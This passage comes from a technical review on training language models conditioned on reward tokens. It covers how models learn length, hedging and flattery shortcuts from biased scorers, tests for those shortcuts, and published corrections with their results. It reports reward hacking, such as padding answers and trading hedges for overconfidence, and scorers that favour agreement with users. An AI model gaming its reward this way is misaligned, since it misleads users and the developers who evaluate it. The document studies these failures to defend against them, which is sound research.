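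Conditioning Llama-3-8B only on the preferred answer's score raised the length-controlled rate from 42.3 to 48.7 when a strong reward model ranked the answers. With a much smaller reward model, the rate rose from 41.8 to 44.7 using one score and to 48.2 using both. In the one-score version, the higher-scoring answer is always the preferred one, so the model can learn without using the target. A developer who used this version might get good answers at target 10 but see little change when lowering the target.

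### A sweep of programming answers

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sweep with a length for every label and a quality measure independent of the scorer, both of which the chat sweep lacks. An AI judge rated the overall quality of training documents on criteria that included writing style, expertise and conciseness, and the researchers put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", in front of each document. The labels grade whole documents rather than answers to a prompt, but they work in the same way as reward tokens.

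Cui and colleagues trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on labelled code, then asked it for programs with each label on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Automatic tests checked whether the programs worked.

| Requested label | Programs that passed | Average characters, passing programs | Average characters, failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58.5% | 769 | 1,080 |
| Medium-low | 60.5% | 805 | 1,085 |
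| Medium | 59.6% | 961 | 1,228 |
| Medium-high | 56.6% | 1,110 | 1,395 |
| High | 50.3% | 1,371 | 1,579 |

Programs that passed their tests were 78% longer under the top label than under the bottom one. If correctness is the measure of quality, this comes close to the definition of a shortcut. The top label also gave the lowest pass rate.

Two features of the experiment weaken the result. For each label, Cui and colleagues used the saved copy of the model that did best with that label, so the amount of training may have varied along with the label. The model may also solve different problems with different labels. A stronger experiment would use the same copy for every label and compare passing programs for the same problem.

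Tests don't measure everything that makes code good. Programs under the top label had more conditional statements and error handling, some of which might be useful in real software. The pattern also did not hold on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, where average length rose from 1,163 characters under "low" to 1,435 under "medium-high", then fell to 1,284 under "high".

The judge's instructions penalised needless verbosity, so a simple preference for length is not the obvious cause. Only about 3.5% of the code received the top score, and Cui and colleagues describe those examples as stylistically narrow and template-like. They suspect the judge gave high scores to conventional, well-structured boilerplate rather than to good code. The top label also made programs more likely to import software unavailable in the test environment. Such errors affected 11.7% of programs under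 "high" and 4.1% under "medium-low".

Results from another model in the study show why a sweep should include low scores as well as the top score and no score. The study used one copy of this model, trained on a broad mix of text and code, for all the labels. Without a label, 3.9% of its MBPP programs used the wrong function name. With the top label, 58.3% did, because the model replaced names like `find_Volume` with longer ones like `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. The tests call each function by its expected name, so most of these programs failed.

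Any quality label, not just a high one, seems to cause the renaming. Pass rates fell from 49.6% without a label to between 12.5% and 25.3% with one. When the researchers supplied the function's first line, all five labels gave pass rates of about 60%. Cui and colleagues call the failures an artefact of the test, but the expected name was in the prompt, so a user could reasonably count the renaming as a mistake.

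In mathematics, the labels affected accuracy. After training on labelled mathematics, the model solved 28.7% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, when the requested label was "low", 52.1% when it was "medium" and 49.4% when it was "high". A conditioned model can therefore learn about quality and style from the same kind of label, and the highest label isn't always the best one to request.

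### How to run a sweep on any conditioned model

The procedure below would test most conditioned models for a shortcut. It needs no access to the training data.

1. Choose several hundred prompts that were not in the training data, including many with answers that can be checked. Add some open-ended prompts, since style varies more there.
2. Generate several answers to each prompt under every available score, and without a score if the model allows it. Use one copy of the model with the same sampling settings throughout, and set the length limit high enough that few answers reach it.
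3. Give the same requests to a comparison model that has not trained on scores. This matters most when the token is a number or an ordinary word, which has a meaning before training.
4. Measure the surface features of each answer, and have its correctness judged separately.
5. Within each prompt, compare correct answers under high and low scores, then do the same for incorrect answers. A consistent difference in style is evidence of a shortcut.
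6. Compare quality between answers of similar length to the same prompt. This shows whether the higher score buys anything other than length.

Steps 5 and 6 test different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might write better answers at every length but still pad them.

Matching average lengths is not enough for step 6, because two models can have similar averages while one writes more on easy prompts and the other on hard ones. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) kept average lengths close in its head-to-head comparisons, with 197 tokens against 184 in one case. Matching answers individually avoids the problem with averages, but the matched answers may be unusual, such as the longest ones under a low score and the shortest under a high one. In the same study, forcing models to write more did not effectively improve quality, which is a reason not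 to match lengths by stretching the shorter answers.

Tests and known answers are the safest way to measure correctness. If people or an AI judge must grade the answers, they should not see the requested score, and an editor should first remove hedges and formatting where this doesn't change the meaning. The judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* accepted fewer correct answers when the answers began with a hedge, so with such a judge a difference in tone could look like a difference in accuracy.

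The surface features need to be counted by the same simple rules at every score. The table uses the word lists for hedges and confidence markers from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026).

| Feature | What to count | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words and characters, plus the share of answers that reach the limit | A low limit hides differences |
| Lists | Lines that start with a bullet or number | Numbered steps may be part of the content |
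| Bold text | Bold phrases | Code can contain the same symbols |
| Hedges | "Might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain", and forms of "seem" and "appear" | "May" can mean permission |
| Confidence markers | "Clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably", "absolutely" | "Certainly!" can be a polite opening |

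The word lists match whole words, except that "seem" and "appear" match in any form, and they skip a match if any of the three preceding words is a negation such as "not" or "never". Researchers should report every measure except length both per answer and per 100 words. Otherwise, a token that only makes answers longer would also seem to add hedges and bold text.

How large a difference to expect depends on what the labels mean. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* that a model learns from the top bin's label to imitate the average answer in that bin. They propose labels that mean "at least this score" instead, so an excellent answer carries several labels, and they drop thresholds below the median.

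These labels would make a sweep less sensitive. In the earlier linear example, with five bins, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, a perfect model's answers differ in length by 1.14 standard deviations between the top and bottom bins. With threshold labels at the 60th and 80th percentiles, the difference is only 0.18 standard deviations, although the top label produces the same length in both cases. A small difference in a sweep may therefore be due to overlapping labels, even if the model has a shortcut.

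### Hedging and tone

No published study appears to measure how a conditioned model's hedging, tone or formatting, such as bold text, changes with the requested score. The nearest evidence on hedging concerns reinforcement learning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained with human feedback used more confidence markers than hedges, while models without that training did the opposite.

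In the same study, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and confident ones 0.82. In preference datasets, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. These results suggest that if a conditioned model is trained on labels from such scorers, a sweep might find fewer hedges at the top token but not necessarily more words like "definitely". A test that counted only confidence markers could therefore miss the change.

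Cui and colleagues give an example of how such a label could arise. Their judge took a point off a worked algebra answer for writing style because the phrase "likely the fraction" introduced "unnecessary uncertainty". The hedge was accurate, since the problem left a denominator unspecified and the answer correctly ended by saying that the result depended on it. One example can't show how often this happened, and the researchers did not count hedges in the trained model's output.

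### Comparing the probability of a fixed text

The second test is the earlier comparison of matched pairs under a high and a low token. For a padded answer $y_p$ and a concise answer $y_c$ with the same content, the top token $h$ and the bottom token $b$ give

$$T = \log\frac{P(y_p\mid h,x)}{P(y_p\mid b,x)} - \log\frac{P(y_c\mid h,x)}{P(y_c\mid b,x)}$$

For a perfectly trained model, Bayes' rule turns this into the log of an odds ratio:

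$$T = \log\frac{P(h\mid x,y_p)\,/\,P(b\mid x,y_p)}{P(h\mid x,y_c)\,/\,P(b\mid x,y_c)}$$

The ratio is the odds that the scorer puts a padded answer in the top bin rather than the bottom bin, divided by the same odds for a concise answer. In the invented Berlin Wall example, the scorer that favours padding put 36 correct padded answers in the top bin and 4 in the bottom bin, odds of 9 to 1. It put 12 correct concise answers in the top bin and 8 in the bottom bin, odds of 1.5 to 1. The ratio is 6, so $T = \log 6$, or about 1.8. For the scorer that ignores padding, both odds are 4 to 1, so $T$ is zero.

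Comparing the two answers under the top reward token alone would be misleading. Every extra word lowers the total probability of a text, which favours the concise answer. Averaging over words can favour the padded one, because stock phrases are easy to predict. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports an example of the latter in a model trained by reinforcement learning. When the reward included the average likelihood of an answer, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, while their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Measuring how much each answer's likelihood changes between reward tokens removes these general tendencies.

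The test suits hedging and formatting because researchers can edit one feature at a time. The hedged and direct pairs in *One Bias After Another* would serve as a template. Log probabilities also add up across the words of an answer, so researchers can see how much each word contributes to $T$. A positive contribution at "Great question!" suggests a habit of opening with praise. The calculation should also include the marker that ends an answer, because a positive contribution there suggests a habit of stopping later.

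Small errors add up over long texts, so a nonzero $T$ for one pair means little. Researchers should use many pairs and compare the results with those for pairs that differ only in harmless wording. They should also run both versions through the same editor, as in double rewriting, so that accidental changes are less likely to bias the comparison.

Reward-augmented DPO needs a modified test because it doesn't train the model to imitate labelled answers. In their theory, Zhang, Liu and colleagues show that an answer's fit to the target equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. If the fit is $-(g-r)^2$, subtracting the value of $T$ for the reference model gives

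$$T - T_{\text{ref}} = \frac{2(h-b)(r_p - r_c)}{\beta}$$

Here $h$ and $b$ are the numerical targets, and $r_p$ and $r_c$ are the judge's scores for the padded and concise answers. The result is positive if the judge scores the padded answer higher, zero if it scores them equally and negative if it scores the concise one higher. Only the sign is reliable, because the training pairs record which answer is closer to the target but not by how much. The reference model must receive the same target sentences, so that the subtraction removes the effect "10 out of 10" already had on that model.

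Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured the probability of fixed answers, but they compared models rather than target scores. Compared with the original model, ordinary DPO sharply lowered the probability of rejected answers that had scored 5 or more, while reward-augmented DPO lowered it only slightly. Repeating the measurement with target scores of 10 and 6, using a padded and a concise version of each answer, would test for a length shortcut.

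The two tests can disagree. If a sweep finds longer answers under the top token but $T$ is near zero, the extra length may come from more detailed content, or the edited pairs may not contain the kind of padding the model uses. If $T$ is positive but the sweep finds no change in length, the model may have learned the preference but rarely write answers where it matters. Scoring the same edited pairs with the original scorer would help locate the cause. If the scorer treats both versions alike but $T$ is positive, that would suggest the model picked up the habit from the mix of training examples or from incomplete training.

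## Experiments that correct the scores before training

A perfectly trained conditioned model reproduces its scorer's biases, so a developer can try to prevent a shortcut by correcting the scores, or how they map to reward tokens, before training. Researchers have tested several such corrections, mostly for length. Almost all of the tests evaluated the scorer alone, used it to pick the best of several answers, or used it for reinforcement learning or DPO, rather than using a conditioned model.

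### Subtracting a fitted length effect

The simplest correction fits a straight line to scores and lengths, then subtracts the slope times each answer's length from its score. It works on any existing scorer without retraining.

However, the slope mixes the scorer's bias with real differences in quality. In the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.25$, the fitted slope is $\beta + \rho = 0.75$, of which 0.5 is bias. The other 0.25 arises because longer answers are better on average. Subtracting the whole slope removes this real difference in quality too, so the corrected score, $q - 0.25\,l + \varepsilon$, penalises length. The table shows what a perfect conditioned model would then do when a user requests a score two standard deviations above the mean.

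| Subtracted per unit of length | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Extra length per point of score, quality fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 (the bias) | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.75 (the fitted slope) | 1.72 | 0 | −0.76 |

Subtracting the whole slope of score against length gives the model a shortcut towards short answers and leaves its quality barely higher than with no correction, even though average length returns to normal. To subtract only the bias, a developer could estimate the slope from pairs of answers edited to differ in length but not content, instead of from natural answers.

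The fitted effect of length also depends on whether one pools answers to different prompts. Huang and colleagues' 2025 calibration method fits a local curve to pooled scores and lengths. *One Bias After Another* tested it on five reward models, each scoring 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. The average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative. On school mathematics questions, the same method made all five within-question correlations positive. One model's accuracy when picking the best of 64 solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after correction.

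The effect of length on reward scores may also not be linear. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone. The two then train alternately, eight steps at a time. The small network continues to fit the length effect, while the reward model learns human preferences and is penalised for any correlation with the network's predictions. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. If the bias adds one point by 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a linear penalty of 0.2 points per 100 tokens subtracts 0.2 points from a 100-token answer and a full point from a 500-token answer, even though the bias raised both scores equally.

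The table gives results for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. For the DPO columns, the researchers replaced the human choices in 8,000 pairs with each reward model's choices and trained a language model on the relabeled pairs. Win rates are against the supervised starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Characters after DPO | Length-controlled win rate after DPO |
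|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 1,089 | 58.6% |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 980 | 57.7% |
| Curved fit | 73.6% | 65.7% | 757 | 62.2% |

Overall accuracy stayed close to 70% throughout. If better answers tend to be longer, equal accuracy in the two groups is not quite the right target. In the linear example with $\rho = 0.25$, the better answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, the same share as in this dataset. A scorer that ignored length and was right 70% of the time would be right in about 71% of those pairs and 68% of the others. The curved fit comes much closer to these figures than the linear penalty does. This comparison assumes the human choices are correct, but they may favour length too. Like the straight line, the curve absorbs any real link between length and quality.

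A correction can shorten answers as intended and still create a new problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting four times.

At the largest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both shifts. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only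 that accuracy and answer length would have missed the damage.

The researchers set these penalties by hand, and the penalties may have been far larger than any length bias in the scorer, Skywork-Llama-8B, which already penalised padding in the mathematics test described earlier. Still, a similar side effect is plausible for reward tokens. Hedges add words, so a length penalty would tend to move unhedged answers into the top bin.

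Flattery could change in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* also examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore raise the share of such answers in the top bin, although in the GRPO runs the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in to users.

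### Separate outputs for quality and length

ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) trains the reward model to separate length from quality. Two linear layers take the same internal representation as input. One is trained to track length, and the other is trained to predict human choices while staying uncorrelated with length. Developers then discard the length output and use the quality output as the score.

ODIN had mixed results in later comparisons. In the bias-fitting experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN, like the linear penalty, changed the reward model's accuracy only slightly. The length-controlled win rate after DPO was 58.9%, almost the same as without correction. But when the reward models picked the best of eight answers, ODIN raised the rate from 68.3% to 71.4% and cut average length from 148 tokens to 115.

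Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that ODIN over-corrected. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model into reward models using WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open-ended questions. They also tested a simpler control that balances the training pairs, so that the preferred answer is longer by a given amount about as often as it is shorter by that amount. The last column gives the average length of answers from a language model trained with PPO on each reward model's scores.

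| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Correlation of score and length | Length after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 261 |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 228 |

Both ODIN and balanced pairs brought the correlation near zero, but they lowered overall accuracy while raising it when people preferred the shorter answer. The linear example predicts this pattern when a correction removes the whole fitted slope and people really find longer answers somewhat better.

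The adaptive method is Bu and colleagues' reply to this problem. They argue that the right weight on length depends on the question, because a request for a simple explanation of a hard topic calls for more detail than a narrow factual question does. Their reward model keeps both outputs and adds a third that reads only the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + w(x)\,r_l(x,y)$$

Here $r_q$ is the quality output, $r_l$ is the length output, and $w(x)$ is the weight on length, which depends on the prompt $x$. The model learns $w$ from the same human choices as everything else.

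In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, a language model trained with the adaptive scorer won 37% and lost 28% against one trained with the uncorrected scorer. Against the same baseline, the ODIN model won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-pairs model won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may favour longer answers, which would particularly disadvantage the balanced-pairs model because its answers were less than half as long as the baseline's.

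The adaptive method restores length's influence, but it can't separate the part that reflects quality from the part that is bias. In the linear example, it could restore some of the 0.5 that is bias as well as the 0.25 that reflects quality, because both appear in people's choices as a preference for longer answers. The adaptive scorer was still 16 points more accurate when people preferred the longer answer than when they preferred the shorter one. In the linear example, a scorer that didn't use length would have a gap of only 2 or 3 points.

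Some evidence suggests that the weight the adaptive scorer gives to length varies with the question. Bu and colleagues lengthened and shortened answers from forums on academia, cooking, baking and law, and measured how much each scorer's accuracy changed. The adaptive scorer relied more on length in forums where people's ratings rose more with length.

On other models, the adaptive method mostly limited the loss of accuracy caused by correction. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 64.5% without correction, 63.3% with the adaptive method and 60.2% with ODIN.

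### Training on pairs that separate content from verbosity

Natural answers rarely differ only in length, so a reward model trained on them can't easily separate length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, therefore made artificial pairs by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers in two ways. One kept the meaning and changed the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other kept the length about the same and made the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

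Suppose a scorer prefers a long answer $A$ to a short answer $B$. The method works as follows:

1. Rewrite $A$ to the length of $B$ without changing its meaning, giving $A'$.
2. Score $A'$ against $B$. If the scorer now prefers $B$, it may have chosen $A$ for its length.
3. Repeat this with several rewrites of both answers. If more than half reverse the preference, count the original pair as length-biased.
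4. For each biased pair, train the scorer to prefer $B$ to $A'$. Also train it to prefer $A$ to $A''$, a version of $A$ with worse content and about the same length.

Using this test, the researchers classified 47% of 49,861 pairs as length-biased. They had chosen pairs whose preferred answer was longer, so the figure doesn't describe preference data in general. The final training set contained about 412,000 pairs.

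They also replaced the original labels with the scorer's preferences, so the new label for $B$ over $A'$ records which answer the scorer scores higher at equal length. Nobody asked people whether they agree. A shortened answer may also have lost a detail that people valued, although a classifier checked that the meaning stayed the same.

One test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the much shorter answer. Training on the artificial pairs raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on this test from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what guessing would score. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, its accuracy was 48.6% before training and 50.6% after. The training removed the model's strong preference for long answers, but these results are little evidence that it could recognise good ones.

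After PPO, the length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model, rose from 19.0% with the original scorer to 37.2% with the retrained one. Average length fell from 2,048 characters to 1,118, and even the ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because Kim and colleagues also trained their own version of ODIN, whose answers were about as short, at 1,026 characters, but won only 11.3% of ordinary comparisons.

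This gain is hard to reconcile with the scorer doing no better than chance on RewardBench. Perhaps the scorer learned to detect the faults in the artificial pairs, such as missing details, and those faults matter more on AlpacaEval's prompts than on RewardBench's. Anyone using such a scorer to assign reward tokens would need to check its accuracy on their own data first.

### Removing a length direction from the scorer

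A scorer can also be corrected from the inside. *One Bias After Another* collected each reward model's internal representation $h$ at the end of long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. The correction removes that direction from every new answer's representation:

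$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1, which removes the direction completely. If the scorer's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the correction changes it to

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)(p \cdot w)$$

This method also subtracts from the score, but it uses the scorer's internal signal of verbosity instead of a word count. The factor $p \cdot w$ is the scorer's own weight on that signal. If the scorer penalises verbosity, the factor is negative and the correction adds the lost points back. The method can therefore correct a bias in either direction.

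The next table shows how often each reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% to 45.8% | 83.7% to 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% to 78.9% | 67.5% to 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% to 84.5% | 71.0% to 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% to 81.9% | 56.2% to 75.5% |
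| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% to 75.3% | 67.7% to 69.8% |

The large gains for Skywork-Qwen-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B come from removing a penalty on verbose answers. DeBERTa favored verbose answers, and it fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because the correction removed an advantage that came only from length. The change for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

The correction reduced average accuracy only slightly on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the general test, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same benchmark, it lowered DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. A developer aiming for zero correlation would count that rise as a failure, although the edited pairs show that AllenAI-Llama-8B had been penalising length.

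The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjustment for length, the answers picked with four of the five corrected models were better than those picked with the uncorrected versions, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks won only 46.2% of the time. For this test the researchers built the direction from the longest and shortest natural answers to each prompt. Those answers can differ in quality as well as length, so the direction may partly reflect quality.

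On mathematics, average best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, nearly all of it from DeBERTa.

#### Hedging, confidence and flattery

The method worked well on hedging. The researchers built a direction from hedged and direct versions of the same answers. The penalty for hedging a correct answer had averaged 22.6 percentage points, and removing the direction brought it close to zero for four models. The DeBERTa model did 3.6 points better when the correct answer was hedged.

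The correction favored hedging selectively, whereas one that raised the score of every hedged answer would have created a new shortcut. A corrected scorer still gave the direct version a higher score when it could pick the right answer by itself, and usually gave the hedged version a higher score when it couldn't. The effect also appeared on RewardBench 2, which the researchers had not used to build the direction. In the 257 cases where the correction changed which of two answers a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 2.4.

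For labels of low, medium and high confidence, the effect of full removal depended on the scorer. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, it raised the correlation between the preferred confidence level and the scorer's accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, removal at half strength raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.33, but full removal cut it to 0.10, and seems to have discarded useful information about how certain that scorer was.

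The method also reduced some reward models' preference for answers in a particular position in a list. For DeBERTa, the standard deviation in accuracy across four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on one set of mathematics questions. The newer models had smaller biases and changed less.

Removal failed on agreement with the user. On one benchmark, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's acceptance of a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0% in cases where the scorer could find the right answer alone. But where the scorer was wrong and the user was right, acceptance of the correct suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The internal signal for agreeing with a user appears to be much the same whether the user is right or wrong.

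This approach also failed to correct a preference for one language model's writing style. Linear classifiers could partly detect such styles in the scorers' representations, but no single direction captured them. The study did not include bold text or lists, which would be natural to try next because researchers can edit them without changing the content.

### Choosing the bins

Even a scorer with no length bias can produce misleading tokens if a program sorts answers to all prompts together, because scores from reward models trained on pairs aren't comparable across prompts. In the invented example below, the scorer doesn't favour longer answers to either of the two prompts.

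| Prompt | Words | Score | Bin across all prompts | Bin within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date question | 10 | 3 | Low | High |
| Date question | 14 | 2 | Low | High |
| Date question | 14 | 1 | Low | Low |
| Date question | 10 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Travel plan | 310 | 7 | High | High |
| Travel plan | 290 | 6 | High | High |
| Travel plan | 290 | 5 | High | Low |
| Travel plan | 310 | 4 | High | Low |

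When the bins are set across all prompts, answers average 300 words in the high bin and 12 in the low bin, so the token indicates the type of prompt but not which answer is better. When the bins are set separately for each prompt, answers in both bins average 156 words.

Even a perfect model, which could tell a date question from a travel plan by the prompt alone, is never trained on a date question with a high token. When a user requests the top score for a date question, the model has to generalise from travel plans and may write too much. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

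In their summarising experiments, Abadal Lloret and colleagues divided each post's 96 summaries into five bins and trained on two summaries chosen at random from each bin. Every post therefore appeared equally often with every token, so the token carried no information about the post. They call per-post binning crucial, but their main results include no run with bins shared across posts, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

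The method needs many answers per prompt, which rules out datasets with only one or two. It also makes the top token relative, so the best of a post's 96 summaries get it even if all 96 are poor. Developers who want the token to keep an absolute meaning could mix in answers to easily checked questions and label those by correctness, but the token would then carry some information about the prompt again.

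Another control sorts the answers to each prompt into length groups and assigns them to bins by their score rank within each group. Every bin then has the same mix of lengths, whatever the shape of the scorer's bias. But this can over-correct, as subtracting the whole slope can.

In the Berlin Wall example, 50 of the 100 answers are short, 20 of them right, and 50 are padded, 40 of them right. Suppose the high bin has room for 28 short and 28 padded answers, and the scorer ranks right answers above wrong ones within each group. All 20 short right answers get into the high bin, but only 28 of the 40 padded right ones do. The bins contain the same share of padded answers, but a right answer is now more likely to get the high token if it is short.

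In the linear example, ranking answers within length groups gives the same order as subtracting 0.75 per unit of length. A developer who knows the size of the bias from edited pairs would do better to subtract that amount and leave the remaining difference in length alone. Balanced bins are safer when length and quality are unrelated among the answers to a prompt. The closest experiment trained a scorer on balanced pairs and then used PPO.

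### What should carry over to conditioned models

Ranking within each prompt is the only one of these controls tested on conditioned models.

| Control | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|
| Linear penalty | Scorer accuracy, best of 8, DPO, GRPO |
| Curved fit | Scorer accuracy, best of 8, DPO |
| ODIN | Scorer accuracy, best of 8, DPO, PPO |
| Adaptive weight on length | Scorer accuracy, PPO |
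| Pairs that separate content from verbosity | Scorer accuracy, PPO |
| Removing a direction | Scorer accuracy, best of 64 |
| Ranking within each prompt | Conditioned models, without a global-bin comparison |

Changes in how a scorer treats edited pairs should carry over most directly to models conditioned on reward tokens, because a perfectly trained model treats such pairs as its scorer does. The results for verbose and hedged answers in *One Bias After Another* are therefore more informative here than a win rate after PPO.

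Best-of-64 results are also fairly close to token assignment, because the chosen answer is the one that would land in the top bin if 64 answers to a prompt were sorted by score into 64 bins. The DPO test of bias fitting resembles token assignment too, since the reward model relabelled existing answers. PPO and GRPO are less similar, because the model being trained can keep moving towards whatever the corrected scorer still overrates.

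Subtracting a length effect changes the spread of the scores, and in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a wider spread acts like a weaker penalty. This problem largely disappears with reward tokens when the scores are divided into bins with equal numbers of examples, because those bins depend only on the order of the scores. The spread would still matter for a model that receives raw numbers as labels.

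Correcting the scores won't help with shortcuts that come from elsewhere, such as the source labels in OpenChat or a half-trained model that has learned length before quality.

The side effects of a correction are easier to check in a conditioned model. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that, for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, so the test has to include answers from the trained model. None of the 30 earlier works it surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved.

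In a single round of reward-token training, the model learns to imitate the labelled answers. Before training, a developer can compare equally correct answers in the top and bottom bins by counting words, hedges, bold text and flattering phrases. If the score correction has replaced long answers with overconfident ones, these counts should already show the difference. With repeated rounds, the model writes new answers each time, so the developer would need to repeat the count on every batch.

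## Experiments that give length and style their own label

A developer can leave a biased score uncorrected and add a separate verbosity label that records the response's length. The main argument for using attribute conditioning to control length is that the helpfulness label no longer has to encode length if the verbosity label already does.

### What a length label changes in theory

Let $a$ be the label for the score and $v$ the label for length. If each label depends only on the prompt and the response, Bayes' rule gives

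$$P(y \mid a, v, x) \;\propto\; P(a \mid x, y)\,P(v \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

When a program sets $v$ by counting words, the middle factor is zero for every response of the wrong length. The remaining responses are about equally long, so a scorer's preference for length can hardly affect the choice among them.

In the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$, requesting a score of 2.45 raises expected quality by 1.63 and expected length by 0.82. If the user also fixes length at its mean, expected quality rises by $2.45/1.25 = 1.96$, because length no longer contributes to the score.

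Part of that gain comes from requesting a score that is rarer among average-length responses. About 2.3% of all responses score 2.45 or more, but only 1.4% of average-length ones do. To match the original 2.3%, the request at average length would be a score of 2.24. That request raises quality by 1.79, which is what an unbiased scorer would achieve.

Fewer training examples fit a request for both a length and a score than a request for a score alone. About 2,300 of every 100,000 responses score at least 2.45, and about 290 of those are in the middle of five equal length bins.

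The label also has to be accurate, and verbosity labels often come from a model's rating instead of a word count. If that rating has the same noise variance as the scorer (0.25), a request for average verbosity still leaves length 0.19 above the mean, about a quarter of the original rise.

Fixing length can also lower accuracy, even with exact labels. In the Berlin Wall example, the scorer that favours padding put 56 answers in the high bin, and 86% of them were right. Among the 15 short answers in that bin, 80% were right, because short answers were more often wrong overall. A perfect model asked for short, high-scoring answers would reproduce that lower rate.

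### SteerLM before it had a verbosity label

None of the original SteerLM's seven labels was for length. Dong and colleagues trained its rating model on 48,800 Open Assistant conversations that people had rated, then used it to label the training data, including another 348,600 conversations without human ratings. After training the language model on these labels, they requested responses with the top quality rating and combinations of the other labels that occur in the data. They rated these responses and trained the model further on them, using the ratings the responses received instead of the ratings requested.

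The default settings put quality and helpfulness at their maximum of 9 and everything else at 0. The 43-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, the 43-billion-parameter model scored 74 points above its nearest rival on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. With human judges, its lead was 59 points.

Dong and colleagues infer from the smaller lead in human ratings that GPT-4 had only a slight bias towards length. However, each rating was uncertain by more than 80 points either way, so the difference between the two leads is weak evidence for this. The comparison with ChatGPT also can't show whether the quality label caused the extra length, because the two models differ in far more than their labels.

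The SteerLM variant's poor result in the earlier chat experiment is also weak evidence about the original SteerLM. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained their variant on its own samples, whereas the original learned mainly from existing datasets and sampled from itself only once.

### What happened when HelpSteer added verbosity

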